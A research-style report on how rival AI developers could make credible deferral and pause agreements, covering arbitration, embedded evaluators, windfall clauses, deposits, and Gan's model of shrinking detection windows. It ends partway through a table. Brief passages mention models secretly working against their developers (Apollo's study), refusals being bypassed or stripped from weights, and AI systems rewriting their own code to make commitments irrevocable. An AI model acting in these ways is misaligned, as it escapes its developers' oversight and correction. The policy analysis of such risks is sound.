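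A body that certifies auditors and decides which models count as frontier models could do much to establish facts. But its neutrality would be open to question. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A developer outside the founding group would have little reason to accept rulings against it.

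FINRA runs its own arbitration service and can suspend a broker that does not pay an award within 30 days. Suspension is a serious threat because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. But an AI developer suspended by a voluntary standards body could leave and keep selling its models, unless customers, insurers or cloud providers insisted on membership.

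### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators come closest to having the evidence an arbitrator would need. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators start with less independence. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

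OpenAI's pilot, announced on 16 November, is narrower. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves the members of these teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

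thezvi welcomes the pilot but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the question an arbitrator would ask in a breach case. Anthropic's arrangement is better suited to it, since METR can report on the company's practices, but it covers promises to the public, not to a competitor.

Publication rules could also shorten the response window. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing early would help attackers, but for a breach of a deferral it would give the offender a head start. An agreement could avoid this by letting evaluators notify the arbitrator at once and publish the details later.

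METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of its evaluation team there, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture, partly because evaluators may work for other companies too. These protections are sensible, but they prevent METR from comparing the two companies to determine which is ahead, and a developer that is losing ground would most like to see that comparison.

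| Arrangement | Establish facts | Rule on breach | Order interim restraint | Divide benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Within each company | No; each board reviews its own company | No | No |
| Planned standards body | Probably, through common tests and certified auditors | Undecided | Undecided | Not in the plan |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, on risks, incidents and practices | Can report a breach but not impose a remedy | No | No |
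| OpenAI's pilot | Yes, on four narrow subjects | No | No | No |
| Contract with an arbitration clause | Yes, if it gives access to evidence | Yes | Yes, through an emergency arbitrator | Yes, if it includes a formula |

Governments could supply the power to stop a developer quickly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. A state shutdown order would not need the developer's consent, but it would presumably respond to a danger to the public, and a competitor's breach of a private deferral agreement might not qualify.

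Anthropic and OpenAI could fill more of the gaps themselves by signing a contract that names an arbitrator and lets the evaluators at each company report to the arbitrator in confidence. The arbitrator could then tell both companies whether a trigger had been met without revealing either company's results. The evaluators' current confidentiality terms would have to change first, and each company would have to accept that an arbitrator chosen jointly with its rival could stop its most valuable project.

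## What could make a leader's promises credible?

Alder and Birch could sign such a contract today, while neither is strong enough to ignore a court. But Alder is worried about later, when Birch may be far ahead. A promise from Birch helps only if, at that point, Birch still can't break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

In the two-period example, the declining developer expects only 0.1 of the next period's benefits if its rival promises nothing. A promised floor of 0.4 gives it 0.3 more, so a rival that has pulled ahead would gain 0.3 by breaking the promise. The penalty for breaking it has to exceed that gain when the time comes. The declining developer also has to believe in the penalty now, because it will wait only if it is at least 52% confident that its rival will honor the floor.

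| Device | What the declining developer receives | How a much stronger leader could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-sharing clause | Part of any enormous profits, if the clause names it as a recipient | Gain power without reporting profits |
| Shares or a merger | Part of the leader's whole value | Move its best models to a company outside the deal |
| Votes or vetoes | The power to block certain decisions | Replace the voters, or act before they can |
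| Deposit with a third party | Money, chips or model weights after a breach | Outgrow the deposit |
| Technical limits on use | Assurance that the leader's models can't do certain things | Remove the limits, or train another model |

### Why costly gestures are not enough

Patell and Guest, writing about how the United States could reassure other countries, warn that a country's intentions can change when new people take office or when power changes the people already there.

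In one formal model, a state signals restraint, its adversary decides whether to attack, and the state then gains an overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Spending money on the signal achieves nothing, because an aggressive state would pay as readily as a restrained one. Both want to avoid an attack, and the money is gone whatever they do later. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise can work, but it must be at least as large as all that an aggressive state would gain from dominance.

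A developer's past spending on safety is weak evidence of how it will treat its rivals once it is ahead. It would be more reassuring if the developer stood to lose something valuable by treating them badly.

### Sharing windfall profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. In its illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

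| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of its profits the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 32% | 40% |

Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

The promise costs less when a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing in 2019 would have cost a company about $650 million in present value if it had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and then keeping them forever. With a 50% chance, signing would have cost about $32 billion. They therefore want companies to sign before any of them has a clear prospect of a windfall.

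O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss how a company might avoid paying under the clause. It could assign the profits to a subsidiary, but the clause can cover the whole corporate group. It could pay the money out as dividends first, but American law requires a company to account for its debts before paying dividends. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. They expect other loopholes to remain. For example, a leader could use its best model mainly for its own research, gaining a great deal of power while reporting modest profits.

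The bigger problem for a declining developer is that the money goes to good causes rather than to competitors. A version that paid competitors would guarantee them a minimum, but at these rates that minimum would reach 40% only if the leader earned about a third of world output.

A developer can also abandon a promise about distant profits as those profits get closer. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2019 decision to cap its investors' returns as a precedent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, by which time investors had much more reason to care about it.

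Even donations to charity can make a race less dangerous, because they reduce what the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such donations to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Without them, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 23% chance of disaster if both know each other's capability. If the winner has to give everything away, neither team gains by cutting safety to win, so the chance of disaster falls to zero. On average, both teams are better off if they consider the donations at most 42% as bad as a disaster. With five teams and an enmity of 1, that limit rises to 93%, because the race is so dangerous without donations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause between countries easier to sustain.

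Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning who was ahead, but under their own formulas, a leader with a large lead seems to prefer leaving. Suppose two teams promise to donate everything and consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause is then worth 0.6 to the leader. Without it, the leader would expect more than 0.6 whenever its capability lead was above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 2. This happens 72% of the time when capabilities are drawn at random, as in the model. A leader would sometimes accept a smaller pledge, but in 56% of races it is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway and gains nothing from any pledge. The clause therefore needs outside enforcement in the cases that a declining developer fears most.

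### Shares, mergers and votes

Shares cover more than a profit-sharing clause does, because they gain value from anything that makes the leader worth more. In the two-period example, a stake of about 26% in Birch was enough to make waiting worthwhile for Alder. But Birch's managers could move its best model into a new company in which Alder had no shares. If Alder thought there was a 50% chance of this, it would need a stake of about 41%, which might be enough to control Birch.

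A smaller stake could be enough if it came with vetoes. Alder might have the right to stop Birch from transferring model weights, issuing a new class of shares, or cutting off Alder's access to Birch's models. Vetoes would also help protect Alder if Birch's intentions changed, because they would still apply after Birch replaced its chief executive.

A constraint on a leader may not reassure rivals if its wording leaves out the actions they fear. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure other countries by giving Congress more control over the use of force, but warn that a 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Similarly, a veto over releasing a model would not stop Birch from using it internally.

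Formal power may also be hard to use against a successful company. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as it was entitled to do. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Birch's employees would probably be even less sympathetic to a competitor with a veto than OpenAI's were to their own board.

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that developers could go further and build a single joint system, through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. They would still have to agree on how much each of them owned and whose goals the system served.

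If two companies merged only part of their AI work, they might still have reason to distrust each other's promises. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if the United States and China promised to share their best models, either could share an inferior one and keep a better one secret. It proposes a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else. Companies could do the same, but only if the joint laboratory had most of their chips and best researchers. If Birch kept a strong team of its own, Alder would still have reason to suspect it of secretly building a better model.

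### Deposits

A deposit held by a third party could back a leader's promise, just as it could back an arbitrator's ruling. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal because it doesn't depend on public anger or on the leader caring about its reputation, but they describe three difficulties with it.

- **When to return the deposit.** If the third party returns it on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and break its promise the next day. The date could instead come well after the leader reaches some level of AI capability, which would give others time to catch up.
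- **How large to make it.** A deposit equal to 0.3 of today's benefits would be just enough to protect the floor of 0.4 today. If AI then made the benefits ten times larger, the deposit would cover only a tenth of what the leader could gain by cheating. The leader could add to it as the economy grew, but it might stop once it was far ahead.
- **How to keep it safe.** A dominant country might simply take the deposit back by force.

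Using chips as the deposit would partly solve the first two problems. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promises, so the deposit would never have to end. If it broke them, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The chips would also probably become more valuable as AI did, unlike a fixed sum of money.

This idea suits companies because many developers already run their models on chips owned by someone else. A cloud provider could agree to switch off the chips Birch uses if an arbitrator found a breach. Birch could avoid this by building its own data centres first, so the agreement would need to cover a minimum share of its total computing capacity. The provider would also have to be willing to lose one of its largest customers, and should not compete with either side.

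Birch could instead deposit its model weights with a third party, which would hand them to Alder if Birch broke the agreement. Software companies make similar arrangements for source code. Handing over the weights would directly reduce Birch's lead, but Birch would have to deposit each new model, and Alder would have to be sure it was getting the best one.

Patell and Guest also discuss penalties that take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint by one of the parties started a waiting period, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council had voted to keep them lifted. An agreement between developers could use the same default, with the deposit going to Alder unless the arbitrator stopped the transfer. That would prevent Birch from gaining by delay, but it would make a false accusation more damaging.

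### Technical limits

In principle, the most reassuring promise is one that the leader can't break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could build AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even for their owner. For example, Birch might promise that its models would not help attack Alder's computers.

Refusals are a weak guarantee at present. Users often find ways around them, and anyone with the weights, including Birch, can remove them cheaply. Removing an ability is also difficult, because a model that is good at ordinary research could still help invent something that gives its owner the forbidden power. Birch might also use a restricted model to build an unrestricted successor.

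Alder would have to check that Birch's known models had the promised limits and that Birch had no hidden models. Patell and Guest discuss special hardware that could enforce limits on what runs on a chip, but its designers think it might take several more years to develop. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, but these have no obvious equivalent between companies.

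### Hard cases and easier ones

Patell and Guest consider an adversary hardest to reassure when it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. They think even a combination of measures might not reassure such an adversary without technical breakthroughs. Real adversaries are likely to be less certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it aggressively. They may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

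The two-period example shows how much such doubts help. Suppose the declining developer thinks it has an 80% chance of losing 0.5 of its strength and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The trust it needs in a promised floor of 0.4 then falls from 52% to 23%. If it thinks the chance of the loss is below about 69%, it will wait even without a promise. These figures still assume that its rival hands over everything it has today.

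Companies have some advantages over states in making deposit agreements. Courts can enforce these agreements between companies, and they are routine in business, whereas a country would give up part of its sovereignty by making one. Reputation is less reliable than a deposit. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and Birch's customers would probably care even less if it broke a promise to Alder. Birch's government could also order it to break the promise, and no private contract can rule that out.

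### Trading technology for restraint

All the devices so far rely on someone else to hold the leader to its word. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain that the follower can enforce by itself. The follower gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons with it.

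If the leader paid the follower in cash to stop, the follower would fall further behind each year. Eventually it would be too weak to resume the race, and the leader could stop paying. Sharing technology instead keeps the follower strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager also show that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too large nor too small. As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth 100, a race lowers each side's payoff by 7, and a race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The leader can share discoveries, which raises the follower's payoff by 20 and lowers the leader's by 20.

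| Follower's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Value of racing to the follower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.5 | The follower would not race, so the leader has no reason to share |
| 25% | 10.5 | The follower prefers the 20 but could credibly resume racing, so the bargain holds |
| 45% | 24.5 | The follower prefers to race |

If the follower has a 25% chance of winning, the leader gets 80 by sharing and would expect only 45.5 from a race, so it keeps its side of the deal. In this example, the bargain works when the follower's chance is between 10% and about 39%.

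The leader therefore has to choose carefully what to share. If Birch gave Alder only medical discoveries, Alder might profit from them but still lose its ability to compete in AI, but if Birch shared its best training methods, Alder might get so close that it would rather race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of competing states, finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Too much sharing could therefore cause the danger that the bargain was meant to prevent.

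AI developers could also find it hard to identify the right range and stay within it. A follower a few months behind may think it has a good chance of winning, and one breakthrough could put it too far behind to catch up. The bargain looks most useful for a developer that is clearly behind but still has enough chips and researchers to be a threat.

### Punishing the act or the broken promise

A regulator could punish all unsafe development, or punish only developers who break a promise to avoid it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches.

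In one model, pairs of developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds of work. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but it may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy successful strategies.

| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Better for developers as a group | If everyone who is unsafe can be punished | If only promise-breakers can be punished |
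|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking the risk | Too much caution, if punishment is cheap and effective | Most refuse to promise and take the risk |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Many still take the risk, if punishment is costly to the punisher | Safety is more common |
| Above 78% | Safety | Most are safe | Most are safe |

Voluntary promises help in the middle range because developers willing to be safe take precautions only if their rival has promised to take them too. A developer that refuses to promise therefore can't exploit a cautious rival.

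Punishment works by slowing the offender down. In one version, it cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins. If punishing instead cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, developers that promise safety and then cheat become more common. An outside institution can punish the offender instead, with similar results.

Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses in their model. Few members of the public would accept a 30% chance of a serious disaster because it was good for the industry, so the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk should be much lower than 33%. The model also assumes that somebody can still slow down an offender, which is plausible in a close race but uncertain once one developer is far ahead.

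### Racing to make commitments

If binding promises are powerful, developers may rush to make them. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes this danger, mainly for advanced AI systems. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

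Something similar could happen with floors. In the two-period example, if a contest reduces each developer's payoff by 0.1, any fully trusted floor between about 0.26 and 0.48 is better for both than a contest today. Suppose Alder irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 0.45, while Birch commits never to promise more than 0.3. Both figures are within the range, but the two commitments together guarantee a contest.

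Kokotajlo argues that even sensible negotiators who see this coming might not wait, because each gains by committing before the others do, though all would gain by learning more first. Two AI systems might both decide to punish bullying, for example, and only later discover that they define it differently. People also disagree about fairness. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the money across fifteen small societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students.

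Kokotajlo also considers the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people today. He thinks AI systems could be worse because they might make a commitment irrevocable by changing their own code. Companies can't do this, since a board can reverse its decisions and the parties to a contract can agree to amend it. A company that bullies one partner will also find it harder to attract others. Commitment races should therefore be much less severe between companies, although anything that makes promises harder to undo also makes a mistaken promise harder to fix.

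Torges argues that today's developers may find it easier to agree than more capable AI systems would later, because the developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. This is a reason to commit early by negotiating a floor before anyone knows who will lead, but not a reason to announce a final demand.

Promises to give are also less dangerous than limits on what a developer will accept. If Alder and Birch each promised its rival a floor of 0.4 in case the rival fell behind, both promises could hold, whichever was made first. Bova and colleagues' version of the windfall clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so signing first doesn't let anyone force the others to act.

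## How does faster progress shorten the life of an agreement?

An agreement that works when developers sign it may fail a year later, even if everyone has kept to it. Faster AI progress makes this more likely in three ways.

Faster progress makes the expected shift in power larger each month. By Powell's condition, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a patient state fights when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points before the two sides can next adjust their deal. Suppose Alder and Birch revise their deal once a year, and Alder expects its chance of winning a contest to fall by 40 points over two years. Alder loses 20 points between revisions, which is below the threshold, so Birch can compensate Alder each time. If progress becomes twice as fast, Alder expects to lose all 40 points before the next revision and has reason to act now.

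Faster progress also makes rules go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by a research group that tracks AI trends, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a developer that replaced its old chips under a fixed limit on computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents a year later.

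Finally, faster progress leaves less time to detect and answer cheating. This can happen even during a complete pause, when nobody's models are improving.

### Why a frozen lead becomes easier to erase

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research, but 81% of its progress at first comes from knowledge it picks up from the leader. It gains less from the leader as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up if the leader stopped. Both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

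Now suppose both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, while their computing capacity doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times as much computing makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and it catches the leader, which is still paused, in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The time does not halve each year because extra chips don't help the follower learn from the leader any faster.

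A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), shows that a lab that waits a year then needs only an eighth of its computing capacity, instead of half, to repeat the research it would have done at full speed. A lab that waited before cheating would therefore have to hide a smaller share of its chips.

This catch-up time, minus any time the leader needs to restart, is the follower's response window in Gan's model. Gan counts the window from the start of the cheating, so detection has to happen within it. Because the window shrinks during the pause, a fixed time limit for detection fails. If inspectors promised to find any secret advance within a year, that would be just about adequate at the start of the pause. But if the follower began cheating in month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already be ahead, even though the inspectors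 had kept their promise.

### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a secret advance. The answer depends on how each country values four outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and its rival never responds (T) | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 1.0 |
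| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 20% | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them advances alone. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of keeping survival (1) and half the value of control (2), so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

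Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If there is one, the leader restarts and both race, because racing is worth more to it than waiting. A country that cheats therefore gets either 1.0 or 3.2, and it prefers to comply if

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w.

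The monitoring level needed, m, is 0.383 divided by the window in months, so halving the window doubles it. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and the agreement raises it by only C − R = 1.5, so a country will refuse if m is above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

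| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch the leader | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. By then, the pause may already have provided most of its benefit. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a 12-month mutual pause and 7% with a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the chance with a 24-month pause is 79%.

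Deterrence in this model is also weak. At the threshold, monitoring has only a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter a country with exactly these values, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent their whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring from the first day, a secret advance would still succeed 51% of the time. A government worried that its rival might be reckless or misjudge its own interests would want a much higher chance of detection.

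### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
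| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never works |

Gan's planned three-year pause sets the 31.8-month limit, because a follower that started cheating later would not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive.

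A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader is dangerous because it doesn't depend on the leader for knowledge. At the start of the pause, it would need 4.4 months to catch up. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with this follower could begin, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

The overall speed of AI development has little effect on how long the agreement lasts. If the full-speed journey from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists takes three years instead of 18 months, the agreement ends at month 19.1 instead of month 18.9. This is partly because Gan keeps the follower's initial catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. Growth in computing while the models do not improve is what shortens the agreement.

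### How far to trust month 18.9

The exact date means little, because Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The conclusion that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it assumes only that the leader is frozen and the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

The most questionable assumption is that overtaking the leader's frozen model is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all three years. But the leader then restarts with far more computing power and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The secret advance is therefore worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's programme. If only finishing first matters, this follower has little reason to cheat.

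Gan also assumes the leader has a fixed 12-month window for a secret advance. If that window shrinks too, and a year's worth of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. The model leaves out false alarms and treats each review separately. If both countries knew that cooperation would collapse around month 19, they might start cheating before then.

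### How fast computing and research are growing

Gan's assumption about computing matches the recent growth in leading developers' computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, equivalent to doubling every six months. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled more slowly, about every nine months since 2024.

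The leading companies' computing has grown faster than the world's total because they have rented a growing share of the world's chips, and that share can't keep growing forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which two companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80% of it within five years. A long pause might also slow the growth in computing, because investors pay for chips partly in the hope of better models.

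Better AI researchers can shorten the response window, just as more chips can. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model decided which experiments to run and a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use one H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts working under the same limits.

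The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the human baseline (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If this trend continued and applied fully to frontier research, delaying the two countries' pause by six months would make a follower's experiments worth four times as much. In Gan's model, that is equivalent to a year of growth in computing. The follower could then catch up in 8.6 months from the start instead of 12, and the agreement would last about seven months instead of 19.

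This is probably too pessimistic. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. The tasks were small and gave quick, clear scores. In a smaller test, hiding the scoring method cut the models' efficiency by roughly half. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none that introduced a fundamentally new component.

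Progress also appears to be accelerating inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, based partly on internal data, also found faster progress.

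A pause that froze AI models would stop most of this acceleration, but a developer that cheated could still use the models that existed when the pause began. *AI breakout time*, a forum essay from September 2026, therefore proposes limiting how advanced permitted models can be, based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most advanced one to dangerous AI. The precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay recommends an estimated margin of two to three years for AI because the estimate could easily be wrong. Under its proposal, the limit would also be lowered if research methods improved, even if that meant destroying existing models. Developers would resist destroying models far more strongly than promising to build nothing new.

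### Why companies have less time

Gan's follower does its own research only as fast as the leader would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Real AI developers are much closer together. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI lab 1 million.

Suppose Alder is three months behind Birch, has two-thirds of its computing and learns nothing from it. By Gan's formula, Alder would need about three months at the start of a pause to catch up if Birch made no further progress, but only about seven weeks a year into the pause. With the values Gan uses, an agreement between them could never begin.

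A company's computing capacity can also increase suddenly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about a quarter of the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A rival that had calculated its response window before the deal would have had to recalculate it.

In other ways, companies are better placed than countries. Courts can punish a company long after it cheats. Suppose a company that cheated would always eventually face a penalty worth 0.5, even if nobody caught it in time. The shortest workable window in Gan's example would fall from 6.9 months to 1.7, and an agreement between Alder and Birch could last about 11 months. This works only if the winner is still weak enough for a court to punish.

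A lead of a few months is also less likely to be decisive for a company, because it still has to answer to its government. If an unanswered secret advance were worth no more than the 2.5 from cooperating, the developers would need no monitoring. Monitoring could also be cheaper, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud providers, which could help check how the two companies use them.

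### Terms that allow for speed

Short renewable terms reduce the expected shift within each term and leave less time to cheat. In the example that began this section, Alder would again lose only 20 points between revisions if the developers revised their deal every six months.

If a term is shorter than the catch-up time and ends with a thorough inspection, the leader should discover any secret advance that routine monitoring missed before the follower can overtake it. In Gan's main example, six-month terms would be short enough until about month 23. But for Alder and Birch, the terms would have to shrink from three months to seven weeks within a year, which would leave little time for inspections or useful safety research. Each renewal would also give one of them a chance to demand more.

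Review dates should depend on computing capacity as well as the calendar. By month 18.9 in Gan's example, capacity has grown about ninefold. If capacity doubled every nine months instead of six, the same growth would take about 28 months. An agreement could require a review whenever any party's capacity, including rented chips, had doubled. It would also need a good measure of capacity, because at the rates in Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run agents triples in the time raw computing takes to double.

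Limiting the growth of computing would do more. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by Rodriguez and Cox, summarises the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which countries use tradable permits to cap that growth at one doubling a year. If computing grew at that rate during the pause and nothing else changed, Gan's equations imply that the window would take about three and a half years to shrink to 6.89 months.

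According to the same summary, the planners think that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. During a full pause, a covert project would only have to pass a frozen model, but it would still be slow. A follower six months behind with 1% of the leader's computing would, by Gan's formula, need about two years to catch up at the start of the pause, and about 16 months if it started a year later. Keeping most chips under inspection therefore gives the leader much more time, even if inspectors never find the rest.

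Any such limit has to be broad. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline.

Developers also need to prepare their responses in advance, because delays in restarting shorten the agreement. In Gan's example, each month the leader needs to restart shortens it by about four months. Restarting can be slow. After OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, it restored the system with heavy restrictions, and its teams had to reorganise their work before training could recover. A paused developer could keep chips and staff ready, although a rival might see this as a sign of cheating. Governments can prepare too. IFP,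 a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

The injured party must also be willing to carry out the response. If Gan's countries believed a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the simulation, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, and a follower that knew this could cheat freely. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. A less dangerous response, such as having a cloud provider switch off the cheater's chips, would be believable from the first day.

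## What can rivals see of each other's progress?

A prepared response to cheating is useless if nobody notices the cheating, and harmful if the cheating never happened. Both risks depend on how much rivals can see of each other's work. Outsiders can learn a good deal about the inputs to AI development but much less about the results.

| What outsiders can see | What they can infer | What stays hidden |
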